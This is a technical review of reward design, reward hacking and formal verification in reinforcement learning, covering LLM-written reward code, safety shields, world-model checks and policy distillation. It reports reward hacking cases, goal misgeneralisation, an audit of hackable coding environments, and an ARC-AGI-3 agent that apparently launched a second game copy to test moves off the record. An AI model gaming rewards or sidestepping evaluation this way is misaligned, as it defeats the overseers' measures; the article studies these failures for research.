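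One draft of the reward program gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time, because circling can earn more than reaching the goal. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.02 on every step is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2 over an endless episode. An agent that has to turn on every third step still collects about 1.3, more than a goal reward of 1. A tool that searches for rewarding loops could find this fault before training.

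Wang and colleagues instead looked for signs of problems in short training runs. If an agent earned a lot of reward but rarely succeeded, the language model received a warning and revised the code. The success rate rose to 97.6%, but much of this gain may have come from general advice about common mistakes. When the language model had the same advice while writing the first draft, revision gave no significant benefit in any of six comparisons after correction for multiple testing. In a small test on another task, removing the warning about high reward and low success raised the success rate from 71% to 100%, so the warning can be a false alarm.

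*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) infers reward code from expert demonstrations, without a task description. A language model proposes reward functions, and the search favours those that give high values to the expert's states and low values to others. An agent then trains on the best function, and the states it visits become new negative examples. In Ant, a simulated walking robot, agents trained on code from two different language models achieved average returns of 5,707 and 6,085, compared with 6,239 for the true reward. Each task took about 2,000 calls to a language model.

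A reward function can distinguish an expert's states from others without capturing the expert's goal. An expert in the corridor holds the key for most of an episode, while a random agent seldom does. A function that rewards holding the key would therefore fit the data well, but an agent trained on it could pick up the key and stand still. The extra negative examples should help expose such errors.

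### WorldCoder's invented rewards

WorldCoder has to write a reward model whose reward is reachable under its own transition model, a condition that Tang and colleagues call optimism. A planner checks this by searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a positive reward and ends the episode. The condition links the two models, since a reward behind a wall that is impassable in the transition model would fail the test.

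WorldCoder needed this condition to solve the harder grid worlds without first training on easier ones. It learned to unlock a door and pick up a box within 100 actions, whereas PPO still failed after 300 million. A version that simply asked GPT-4 for a new reward function had trouble following new instructions. The condition ensures that a reward is reachable but doesn't ensure that it is the right one.

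The paper prints some of the learned code, so we can check it. One early guess at the reward function gives 1 for each step towards a box, 100 for picking up the green box, and −0.01 for stepping away. Turning gives no reward or penalty. The agent could therefore step closer, turn around, step away and turn around again, which takes six actions and earns 0.99. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating this forever is worth about 17, so a good planner would still fetch a nearby green box. Without discounting, it would use any spare time to repeat the loop before fetching the box. WorldCoder's next version, which Tang and colleagues describe as correct, gives 1 for carrying the green box and no other reward.

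The reward function for Sokoban avoids this problem. It gives 1 when a box reaches a target and -1 when the box leaves, so pushing a box on and off the target gains nothing.

### Different rewards, same best policy

These Sokoban terms follow a pattern that Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, called potential-based shaping. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which in Sokoban is the number of boxes on targets. The new reward for a step from s to s′ is

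r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over T steps, the added terms sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the episode never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. For episodes that end, Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, note that the final state's potential has to be zero. Every plan's return then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the same. (The Sokoban terms leave out γ, so they match the formula exactly only without discounting.)

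*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses an example with three states, numbered 0 to 2, and γ = 0.9. "Forward" moves the agent from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, where the episode ends. The other action always leads to state 0. Program A is the paper's original reward, and program B adds shaping with potentials of 0, −5 and 0.

| Step | Program A | Program B |
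|---|---|---|
| Forward from 0 to 1 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Forward from 1 to 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Stay in 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Back from 1 to 0 | −0.1 | 4.9 |

Going forward twice is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under program A and −4.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 0.9 under program B. Under both programs, staying in state 0 forever is worth −1 and moving back and forth is worth about −0.47. The best policy is therefore the same for both, although someone reading program B might conclude that it encourages the agent to retreat.

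Automated tools can make the same mistake. An ordinary equivalence check would report that the programs differ on three of the four steps. A search for rewarding loops that ignored discounting would find that a trip from 0 to 1 and back gives a total reward of 4.9 − 4.5 = 0.4, although its discounted value is −0.09. A better check uses a solver to determine whether any potentials explain the differences. The step that stays in 0 requires Φ(0) = 0, the first forward step then requires Φ(1) = −5, and these values also explain the other two steps.

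Hounwanou and colleagues use a language model's progress scores as potentials, so that wrong scores may slow learning but can't change the best policy. Eureka and Text2Reward offer no such guarantee. But the theorem as stated allows any bounded potential, including a nonzero one in the final state, which their numerical check uses. The best policy stayed the same in all four of their tests, but a nonzero final potential can change it. If the final state, state 2, had a potential of −10 and the other states had 0, the final step would earn 1 − 9 = −8, and staying in state 0 would be better. The guarantee can also fail when the language model sets a new subgoal, because the scores before and after the change no longer cancel.

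### Simplifying a reward before reading it

Jenner and Gleave use shaping to make rewards easier to read. Their method searches for the potentials that give the simplest equivalent reward, for example the one with the smallest average size or the smoothest changes over time. In a grid world with a single rewarded goal, the method recovered something close to the original reward from several confusing shaped versions. It uses only the reward function's outputs, so it also works on neural networks.

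The simplest version isn't always the most informative. In the three-state example, the absolute values of the four rewards add up to 15.5 in program B, 1.2 in program A and 0.48 in the version with the smallest possible total. That version gives 0 for both forward steps, −0.19 for staying and −0.29 for going back, so it penalizes the agent's possible mistakes but gives no reward for reaching the end. Jenner and Gleave recommend showing people several simplified versions.

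Rewards learned from preferences or demonstrations still looked noisy after this treatment. Since shaping can't remove the remaining noise, the researchers conclude that it probably reflects real errors in what the system learned. They warn that one of two equivalent rewards can be easier to learn from than the other, so agents trained on them may behave differently.

A distance between reward functions lets researchers compare them without reading either. EPIC, one such distance that Gleave and colleagues published in 2021, is unaffected by differences due to shaping or scale. It can show whether two training runs produced similar rewards, but it can't show whether either is right unless the true reward is known.

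### Automatic checks on reward code

Reward functions are often short, so they should be good candidates for program analysis. But studies that use a solver or model checker to prove properties of learned reward code are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026.

Most systems test only whether the code works. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes tests of whether the code runs and returns output of the right shape and type. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025) counts errors such as undefined variables and division by zero, and reports that analysing the environment's code first reduces them. The corridor's faulty reward function would pass all these checks.

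Researchers have searched harder for faults in rewards for coding agents, which usually depend on whether a program passes a set of tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used language models to look for solutions that pass the tests but behave differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 found one for 22.4% of 49 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. A stronger model may find faults that a weaker one missed, so a failed search is weak evidence that a reward is sound.

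The fault can also lie outside the reward code. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a system of coding agents, describes 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments, which the developers audited using records of the agents' behaviour. One environment exposed the correct solution in its version history, a leak that a proof about the reward function wouldn't reveal.

### When a simplified reward is safe to optimise

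A readable reward function is often a simplified proxy for what people want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when it is safe to optimise such a proxy. They call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, it favours one and the true reward favours the other.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms.

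Randomness makes the second proxy hackable too. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic with probability 0.6 and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. Their values under the proxy are 0.6 and 0, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the agent may use any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected return. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights, so unless one of these conditions holds, some change in these frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist.

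The 17-leaf tree for Chase is almost certainly hackable in this sense, since it ignores the difference between distances of 20 and 40. Yet agents that planned with it did slightly better than agents that planned with the true reward. The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not whether an agent will find it or how much damage it would do. In an earlier experiment that Skalse and colleagues cite, optimising a proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

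### A readable reward does not reveal a network's goal

A planner uses its reward code for every decision, so the code shows what the planner optimizes. But in the experiments in Eureka, GRACE and Wang et al., the code serves only to train a policy network, which chooses actions without it once training ends.

Several goals may have earned the same reward during training, and the network may have learned the wrong one. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gives a well-known example from CoinRun, a platform game that rewards agents only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end. The reward was correct and fits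 in one line, but nobody could have predicted this behaviour just by reading it.

The same could happen in the corridor, even with the repaired reward function. Once the door is open, "reach the goal" and "go as far right as possible" lead to the same actions, because the goal is always in cell 9. A network could learn either rule and earn the same reward. To find out which rule it learned, someone would have to place the goal to the left of the agent and see which way the agent goes, or examine the network itself.

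## Experiments in which automated tools check a learned model

A checked world model can be used to restrain an agent even if nobody knows what goal its network has learned. If a tool can work out from the model which actions are dangerous, software called a shield can block them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes an early version, which estimates a model of the environment from data, uses model checking to compute the risk of each action, and blocks the riskiest. But a shield computed from a wrong model may allow a dangerous action, and much of the later work tries to address this problem.

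### Changing a model and its proof together

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) gives the agent several candidate models instead of one. Each candidate has differential equations for how the environment changes, a control program that determines which actions are allowed, a safety property, and a proof that the control program keeps the property true. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, checks the proof.

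For example, if braking reduces a car's speed by B metres per second every second, the car needs v²/(2B) metres to stop from speed v. The proof uses the invariant that the car's distance to an obstacle ahead is always greater than this stopping distance. If measurements show that B = 5, an update replaces B with 5 in the equations, the control program and the proof. The new model then has a valid proof, so nobody has to start again. Fulton and Platzer call this a verification-preserving model update.

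Other updates change more than a number. One adds noise to the equations, makes the control program more cautious to allow for it, and extends the proof to match. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle, so the control program must keep the car away from the whole circle. A third needs no initial model. It takes recorded data and a safety property, learns linear differential equations, and derives a control program and a proof, provided the solutions of the equations are simple enough for an algorithm to analyze.

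### Safe under every remaining model

At each step, the agent may take only the actions that every remaining candidate allows. KeYmaera X also produces a runtime monitor for each candidate, which checks whether the candidate could have produced the change that followed an action. If not, the agent discards that candidate.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its three candidates have B = 4, 5 and 8, which give stopping distances of 50, 40 and 25 metres. The agent therefore has to stay more than 50 metres away. It then brakes for a second and loses 8 metres per second. This rules out the first two candidates, so the agent can safely drive closer in future. A variant of the algorithm speeds this up by favouring safe actions for which the candidates predict different results, such as tapping the brakes.

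The guarantee holds only if one of the initial candidates is accurate. In that case, the monitors never discard the accurate model and the agent takes only actions that model permits, so it never reaches an unsafe state. If the road is icy and the true value is B = 3, however, the car needs about 67 metres to stop and may be only 51 metres away when it first brakes. The monitors would correctly reject all three candidates, but too late to stop the car in time. With no candidates left, the basic algorithm as printed would then allow every action. A real system would need an emergency rule for this case.

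Adding candidates makes it more likely that one is accurate but leaves the agent fewer permitted actions. The theorem requires at least one action in every state to be safe under all the candidates, and a candidate that assumes very weak brakes could make it impossible to drive at a useful speed.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method in two driving simulations. In the first, a car followed another car while an unknown factor that could change between episodes multiplied its acceleration. The agent had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 under their earlier method, and earned more reward. In the second, a car had to cross an intersection with another car in it and then avoid a pedestrian who might step into a crosswalk. The agent restored the full set of candidates when it moved from one task to the next.

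Fulton and Platzer designed these experiments so that the true model was among the candidates. The results therefore support the theorem but don't show how often its condition would hold on a real road. They also translated the monitors into Python by hand, and the proofs don't cover that translation.

### Hunt's thesis

The condition is easier to meet if people already know the relevant physics. VSRL, the first of three projects in Hunt's MIT thesis on symbolic world models, relies on such knowledge. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020), people supply the equations and the safety property, and KeYmaera X proves the control program safe. The system learns only a policy and an object detector, which finds the positions of dangerous objects in camera images. If the policy proposes an unsafe action, a monitor replaces it with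 a random safe one.

Their simplest example is an agent that must not hit an obstacle at distance d. Let T be the longest time between decisions and ε a margin for errors in the detected position. The agent may choose an acceleration a only if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv).

This means the agent could accelerate for the whole time T and still stop before the obstacle. With v = 10, B = 5, T = 0.5 and ε = 1, an acceleration of 2 requires a distance of more than 18.35 metres, and coasting requires more than 16. So at 17 metres the agent may coast but may not accelerate at 2. The proof covers every sequence of permitted choices, however long.

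Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with PPO in four simulated environments. PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, and VSRL took none. VSRL's final reward was similar in three environments and much higher in the fourth. One environment rewarded the agent for cleaning up messes, and the agent could increase its reward by hitting obstacles to create more of them. VSRL's shield blocked this exploit without any change to the reward function.

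The simple graphics in these environments made it easier for the detector to stay within its error margin. If the detector missed an obstacle completely, the monitor would allow the agent to collide with it. Hunt and colleagues suggest applying adversarial robustness tools to the detector next.

The thesis's second project, SPARSER, is a planner that gains efficiency by using the structure of events in a symbolic world model. The third, PWM, combines symbolic and neural methods to learn a world model from actions and observations, including visual ones. Hunt presents PWM as an efficient way to obtain a model. The safety proofs and the learned world model therefore belong to different projects.

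*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) presents a method for proving a controller safe when some functions in the environment model are unknown. People state constraints on those functions, and the proof covers every environment that meets the constraints.

### Shields computed from learned models

Other researchers have computed shields from models that the agent itself learns. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) presents SPICE, which updates its model and shield throughout training. The shield uses the weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition on the next few actions that guarantees safety under the model.

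In their example, a car has a speed of 0.9 and a speed limit of 1. At each step its speed changes by 0.1 times the acceleration, plus noise of at most 0.01 in either direction. To stay within the limit for two steps, the accelerations a₀ and a₁ must satisfy

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.

The first acceleration can therefore be at most 0.9, and the two accelerations can add up to at most 0.8. If the policy proposes an acceleration of 1, the shield reduces it to 0.9, and the car has to slow down in the second step.

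SPICE had far fewer safety violations on average than neural methods, but it still had some. In the first round of training, SPICE has no model, so the agent acts without a shield. Later, it approximates the learned model with a linear one near the current state, using an error bound that holds only with high probability. SPICE also checks only a few steps ahead, so it may allow an action that makes a later crash unavoidable.

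*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) comes closest to applying program analysis to a learned symbolic world model. Its system, VELM, learns the environment's dynamics as formulas. VELM then uses reachability analysis, which bounds the states an agent can reach, to find a region that is safe under those formulas, and a shield keeps the agent inside it. VELM greatly reduced safety violations in several environments.

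The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against using the same safety label for different guarantees. VELM's guarantee is formal but holds relative to a learned model. Other methods offer robustness to disturbances of limited size, or only good results on hardware. According to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), proving safety with a learned model would require a formal guarantee of the model's accuracy.

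More data can improve a shield, but each new version disrupts the agent's learning. The system in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a Markov decision process during training and recomputes its shield at intervals. The first update, after 1,000 episodes, typically changed the shield most. It changed which actions the agent could take, so the agent's reward fell until its policy adapted. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses learned models to warn of danger instead of choosing actions, and proves that its monitors converge to an ideal one.

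Automated checking doesn't require a readable model. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, trained controllers that are proven safe for a limited number of steps under a neural network dynamics model. *RECREG* (2026) can use Dreamer's latent world model, but its guarantees depend on the model being correctly calibrated. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a statistical model with a backup policy designed for safety.

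Readability still matters for judging what a proof guarantees. Fulton and Platzer argue that engineers have to understand a learned model to know which safety properties their system has, because every guarantee is relative to a model. Someone who reads "B is 4, 5 or 8" can ask whether those values still hold on ice. The same assumption is much harder to find in a network's weights.

### A language model writes the Markov decision process

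Language models have made it easier to produce models in a format that a checker accepts. In *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications*, Saccon, De Martini and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o worked examples and a plain English description of a robot's task. GPT-4o wrote a knowledge base in Prolog, a logic programming language, with the initial state, the actions and the rewards. A separate program applied every possible action to every reachable state and wrote the result as a Markov decision process in PRISM's format. The model checker Storm then computed the policy with the highest probability of success or the best reward.

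A person still has to check the knowledge base and correct its mistakes before the other steps. The experiments covered 15 tasks, in which a robot handed building blocks to a person, drove through a factory or moved balls with grippers. The paper's results table lists errors in two of GPT-4o's knowledge bases, but its text describes errors in three. The errors were small, such as `ball3` instead of `ball3_position`, and GPT-5-mini made none.

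Wrong probabilities would be harder to notice. The language model couldn't work them out, so experts had to provide them. When an outcome can happen in several ways, the software divides the outcome's probability equally among them. For example, if a person takes a certain block with probability 0.75 and could put it on either of two pillars, each pillar gets 0.375, even if people usually prefer the nearer one.

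In three of the five factory tasks, the policy with the highest probability of success always succeeded in simulation. In the other two, it succeeded in only 1.5% and 7.0% of runs, which Saccon and colleagues attribute to actions that had limited effect. The success rates could be equally low if the language model had described an action wrongly, and Storm's results would not distinguish between the two causes.

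*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally. A generated model can run and be internally consistent but leave out a relevant person or action, and a correct planner can't make up for the omission. In *VeriPlan* (2025), users confirm a set of rules, and a model checker tests a language model's plan against them. This gives users control over the specification, but they still have to think of the right rules.

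### Replay checks in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games whose rules and goals an agent must discover by playing. Rodionov's first coding agent for these games, tested in May 2026, checks its Python model by replaying past actions. Its plan executor simulates a plan in the model while carrying it out in the game, and stops as soon as the two differ. The executor is a runtime monitor, although the agent can bypass it. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games.

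An agent might not use its own model if it can find something better. In an early version of the experiment, one agent apparently started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without affecting its score. Rodionov closed this loophole before the reported tests.

In July 2026, Rodionov compared four variants of the agent to test which parts of the design helped. The simplest was required only to keep written notes about the game, although it could run short scripts. The second also had to maintain an executable model. The third was also prompted regularly to simplify its model by replacing special cases with general rules. The fourth added replay checks, templates and a fixed structure for the program. Scores run from 0 to 100 and depend on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players.

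| Language model and effort | Notes only | With a program | With simplification | With replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | not tested | not tested | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | not tested | not tested | 98.8 |

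Requiring a program, without the other additions, improved the score in only one of four settings. Adding simplification then helped in three of four. The variant with replay checks always scored highest, but in the first four settings it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the variant with notes. Using a better language model or more reasoning effort often made a larger difference than the choice of variant.

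The smaller differences could be chance, because each variant played each game only once per setting. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the replay variant scored 4.76 on a game where it had scored 100 in another setting. A score of 90 on that game would have raised its average by 3.4 points, more than its 2.3-point lead over the variant with notes. The benefit may also come partly from the templates and fixed structure. The tests with GPT-5.6 Sol used updated versions of both variants. That model was also released after the games became public, so its training data may have included them.

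Other agents for these games work differently. According to Rodionov, the system in *OPINE-World* (2026) checks models of the game's objects by exact replay. In *Tycho* (2026), the agent decides whether to use a program at all.

### Replay and proof

Rodionov's replay verifier checks that the program reproduces every cell of a 64 × 64 image after each recorded action, except at the end of an attempt. A second verifier checks that the planner can find a way to finish each solved level inside the program. Neither tool proves properties of all states, such as that a player can never pass through a wall. That would require analyzing every reachable state or proving an invariant.

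A successful replay can give a statistical guarantee under some conditions. Aguilar Martín proved one for functions that infer the hidden parts of a game. If a function makes no errors in N independent random games, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that it makes an error in another random game is at most ln(1/δ)/N. For 2,000 games and 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.15%.

A coding agent's history doesn't meet these conditions, because the agent chose its actions deliberately and repaired the program until it matched the observations in that history. A match is therefore not an independent test. Even a valid bound applies only to random play. In the game that Aguilar Martín designed to hide an error from random play, the planner lost every time. A systematic search of the game's states found the error after 17 states and didn't need a skilled player, but the time such a search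 takes can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

The word "verified" can be misleading. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, an agent trains on answers computed by a world model that it has built and verified. Those answers are exact relative to the model, but wrong wherever the model is wrong about the real environment.

### Faults that the checks found

| Study | Source of the specification | What the tool established |
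|---|---|---|
| Fulton and Platzer | The researchers | No unsafe state at any time, if one candidate is accurate |
| Hunt and colleagues | The researchers | The same, if the equations and the detector are accurate enough |
| Anderson and colleagues | The researchers | Safety for the next few steps, if the error bound holds |
| Wang and Zhu | The researchers | A region that is safe under the learned formulas |
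| Saccon and colleagues | A language model, from an expert's description | The best policy for the generated model |
| Rodionov | The recorded observations | Agreement with past steps |

Fulton and Platzer, Hunt and colleagues, and Saccon and colleagues report no case in which a theorem prover or model checker found a fault in a model that a person had missed. In the driving simulations, the monitors rejected candidates that the researchers knew might be wrong. In the robot tasks, an expert or the Prolog interpreter could easily spot the mistakes in the knowledge bases. Replay revealed real errors in the coding agents' programs, but no person had reviewed those programs first. Aguilar Martín deliberately built the faults into his games.

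This is weak evidence against the tools, since most of these researchers wanted to control an agent and weren't looking for faults in its model. A theorem prover can catch some mistakes. For example, the equations x′ = −y and y′ = x describe an obstacle moving in a circle, because x² + y² changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0. If someone typed y′ = −x instead, the rate would be −4xy, and the prover would reject a proof that the obstacle stays on the circle. But if the equations were typed correctly and the real obstacle moved in a straight line, the proof would succeed, and only a runtime monitor could reveal the error.

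A monitor can reveal an error only after the agent has acted. In the corridor, a monitor that compared predicted and actual rewards would expose the faulty reward model at the second pick, which wastes only one action. On the icy road, a monitor might reveal an error only after a crash.

It is hard to find studies, even from 2026, that run a theorem prover or model checker on Python world models like those of WorldCoder or PoE-World. The formal proofs described here mostly concern equations of motion and small Markov decision processes, while researchers have mainly checked the larger learned programs by testing them on recorded or sampled steps.

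## Experiments that turn trained neural networks into programs

Most trained agents contain no program for these tools to check, because their policies are neural networks and many of the agents learned without a separate world model. Querying a policy with either-or goals can recover transition probabilities, but not the rule by which the policy chooses actions. Researchers have therefore tried to turn trained networks into programs. Training a program to imitate a network is called distillation. In most of these experiments the network is a policy, so the program describes the agent's actions rather than its predictions.

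### Imitating a network with a decision tree

The obvious method is to record the network's play and fit a program to the recorded states and actions. This often works badly, because the program learns what to do only in states that the network visits. One mistake can take the program to a state it has no examples for.

In the corridor, a network that plays perfectly passes through 11 states before the goal. Suppose a program copies the network in ten of them but walks right in cell 3 instead of picking up the key. It then reaches cell 4 without the key, a state that isn't in any recording. If it keeps walking right, it gets stuck at the locked door forever.

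Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addressed this problem with a method called VIPER, which queries the network repeatedly:

1. Let the network play, and record its action in every state.
2. Fit a decision tree to the records.
3. Let the tree play, and look up which action the network would take in each state the tree visits.
4. Add these states and actions to the records, and fit a new tree.
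5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the tree that performs best in validation.

In the corridor, step 3 would take the tree to cell 4 without the key. The records would then include the network's action there, presumably "left", and the next tree could learn from it to turn back.

An older algorithm, DAgger, already worked this way. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action does more harm. The weight of a state s is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the network's expected return from s and min Q(s, a) is its expected return if it first takes the worst available action. In Pong, for example, a wrong move matters much more when the ball is about to pass the paddle than when it is far away.

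The weighting made the trees much smaller. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to get a perfect score of 21 in Atari Pong, while DAgger needed one with 7,967. The network took images as input, while the trees took seven numbers extracted from those images, such as the ball's position and velocity. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always find the rules that led such a tree to an action, but people can't do this themselves if the tree is deep.

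A solver can check decision trees that people can't. Bastani and colleagues demonstrated this on a simplified Pong, where the ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the fourth side. Their 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games, and they then tried to prove that it never loses. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so a ball that starts in the upper half should return there within 40 steps. If it does so from every such start, the tree can play forever. To check this, they wrote the game's rules and the tree as one formula covering all 40 steps and passed it to Z3, an SMT solver.

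Z3 found a counterexample in which the paddle oscillates and misses a ball that starts near the edge of the screen. After the researchers added one rule at the top of the tree, Z3 proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

The original network didn't have this fault, so the distillation must have introduced it. The researchers note that they can't tell whether the network has other faults. The proof helps if the repaired tree replaces the network, but it doesn't apply to the network itself.

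### Forty thousand distilled policies

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment to test how well distillation works across tasks. They distilled networks from a public collection into about 40,000 simpler policies for eight simple control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. The simpler policies were linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose tests combine several variables, and very small neural networks. To compare them on equal terms, the researchers translated them into plain Python without loops or array operations.

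On the simple control problems, the distilled policies almost always matched the original network's reward. On the robot tasks and Atari games, they fell short on average, even with the best imitation method. Some small programs solved Pong, where the input was 20 numbers describing the objects on the screen, but none solved Seaquest, where the input was 180 numbers. No type of policy was best on every task. A tree gave the best balance of simplicity and reward in Pong, and a small neural network did so in a lunar landing task.

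The researchers measured a program's simplicity by the time it takes to compute one action, as a proxy for the effort of following a single decision, and by its size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. Trees were faster than small networks because each decision follows only one branch, but a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Neither measure shows whether anyone understands the program, and finding that out requires tests with readers.

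Kohler and colleagues also timed a solver on random queries, each asking whether any state in a given range leads to an action in a given range. They tested only the small neural networks, and the time needed to prove that no such state exists grew exponentially with network size. They left out trees because trees need a different solver, so the times would partly reflect the difference in solvers. Bastani and colleagues had earlier compared trees and networks by measuring how far a state can change before the policy's action changes. This took under three seconds per state for the Pong tree. For a comparable network, Reluplex, a solver for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Trees are probably much easier to verify, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the solvers differed.

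These results concern reward, and two policies can earn the same reward with different actions. In some tasks, simpler programs scored higher than more complex ones, perhaps because simplification removed quirks that didn't generalise. Removing such quirks helps if the program will replace the network, but it makes the program a worse description of the network, because readers can't see the network's mistakes in it.

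### Agreement on 99% of steps

Fidelity is how often an extracted program gives the same output as the network on a stated set of inputs. If fidelity is 99% and disagreements are independent, the program and the network agree on every step of a 100-step episode with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the other 63% of episodes, they choose different actions at least once. They may then reach different states, and the program can be useless for explaining what the network does in the rest of the episode.

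| Agreement per step | No disagreement in 100 steps | No disagreement in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent. If they cluster in a few unusual situations, more episodes will have none, but the program will be unreliable in those situations.

A program can also have high average agreement with the network and still be wrong in rare states. Suppose a robot faces an emergency on one step in 10,000. A program that disagrees with the network in every emergency, but nowhere else, agrees with it on 99.99% of steps. A test on 5,000 independent steps would contain no emergency with probability 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%, and the program would then match the network on every step tested.

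Bastani and colleagues proved with a simple example that fidelity can rank two programs in the wrong order. An agent starts in the middle of a row of cells. The largest reward lies below the second-to-last cell on the left, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right-hand end. The best policy goes left and then down. A program that always goes left agrees with the best policy in all but one of the cells that policy passes through, but earns nothing, whereas a program that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the maximum.

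### Automata from networks with memory

A decision tree's output depends only on the current input. Many policy networks are recurrent, meaning they have a memory, called the hidden state, which is a list of numbers carried from one step to the next. An automaton can describe such a network if its memory can be reduced to a few distinct states.

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) extracted automata from networks that played six Atari games. They inserted a component that compresses the hidden state into units with values of −1, 0 or 1, and a similar one for the image features. Then they ran the modified network, recorded which combinations of values followed which, and merged the equivalent ones. A hidden state compressed into 64 units has 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, possible combinations. In Pong only 373 of them occurred,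 and merging reduced these to three.

| Game | Network's score | Best automaton's score | Memory states | Observation symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 13 | 79 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 6 | 27 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 8 | 30 |

Some of these automata revealed facts about the networks that are hard to see by watching them play. The Pong policy does not use its memory and chooses each action from the current observation alone. The Bowling policy ignores the screen and repeats a fixed sequence of actions, which can work because the researchers used deterministic versions of the games.

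In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The network does this, but the automaton doesn't and waits until time runs out. The situation is so rare that this fault would hardly lower the automaton's fidelity, yet it contributes to the loss of almost half the score.

The small numbers of states also make the automata look more readable than they are. A neural network still converts each image into an observation symbol, and Koul and colleagues had not worked out what the symbols mean. A model checker could find which symbols lead to "fire", but not what is on the screen when those symbols occur.

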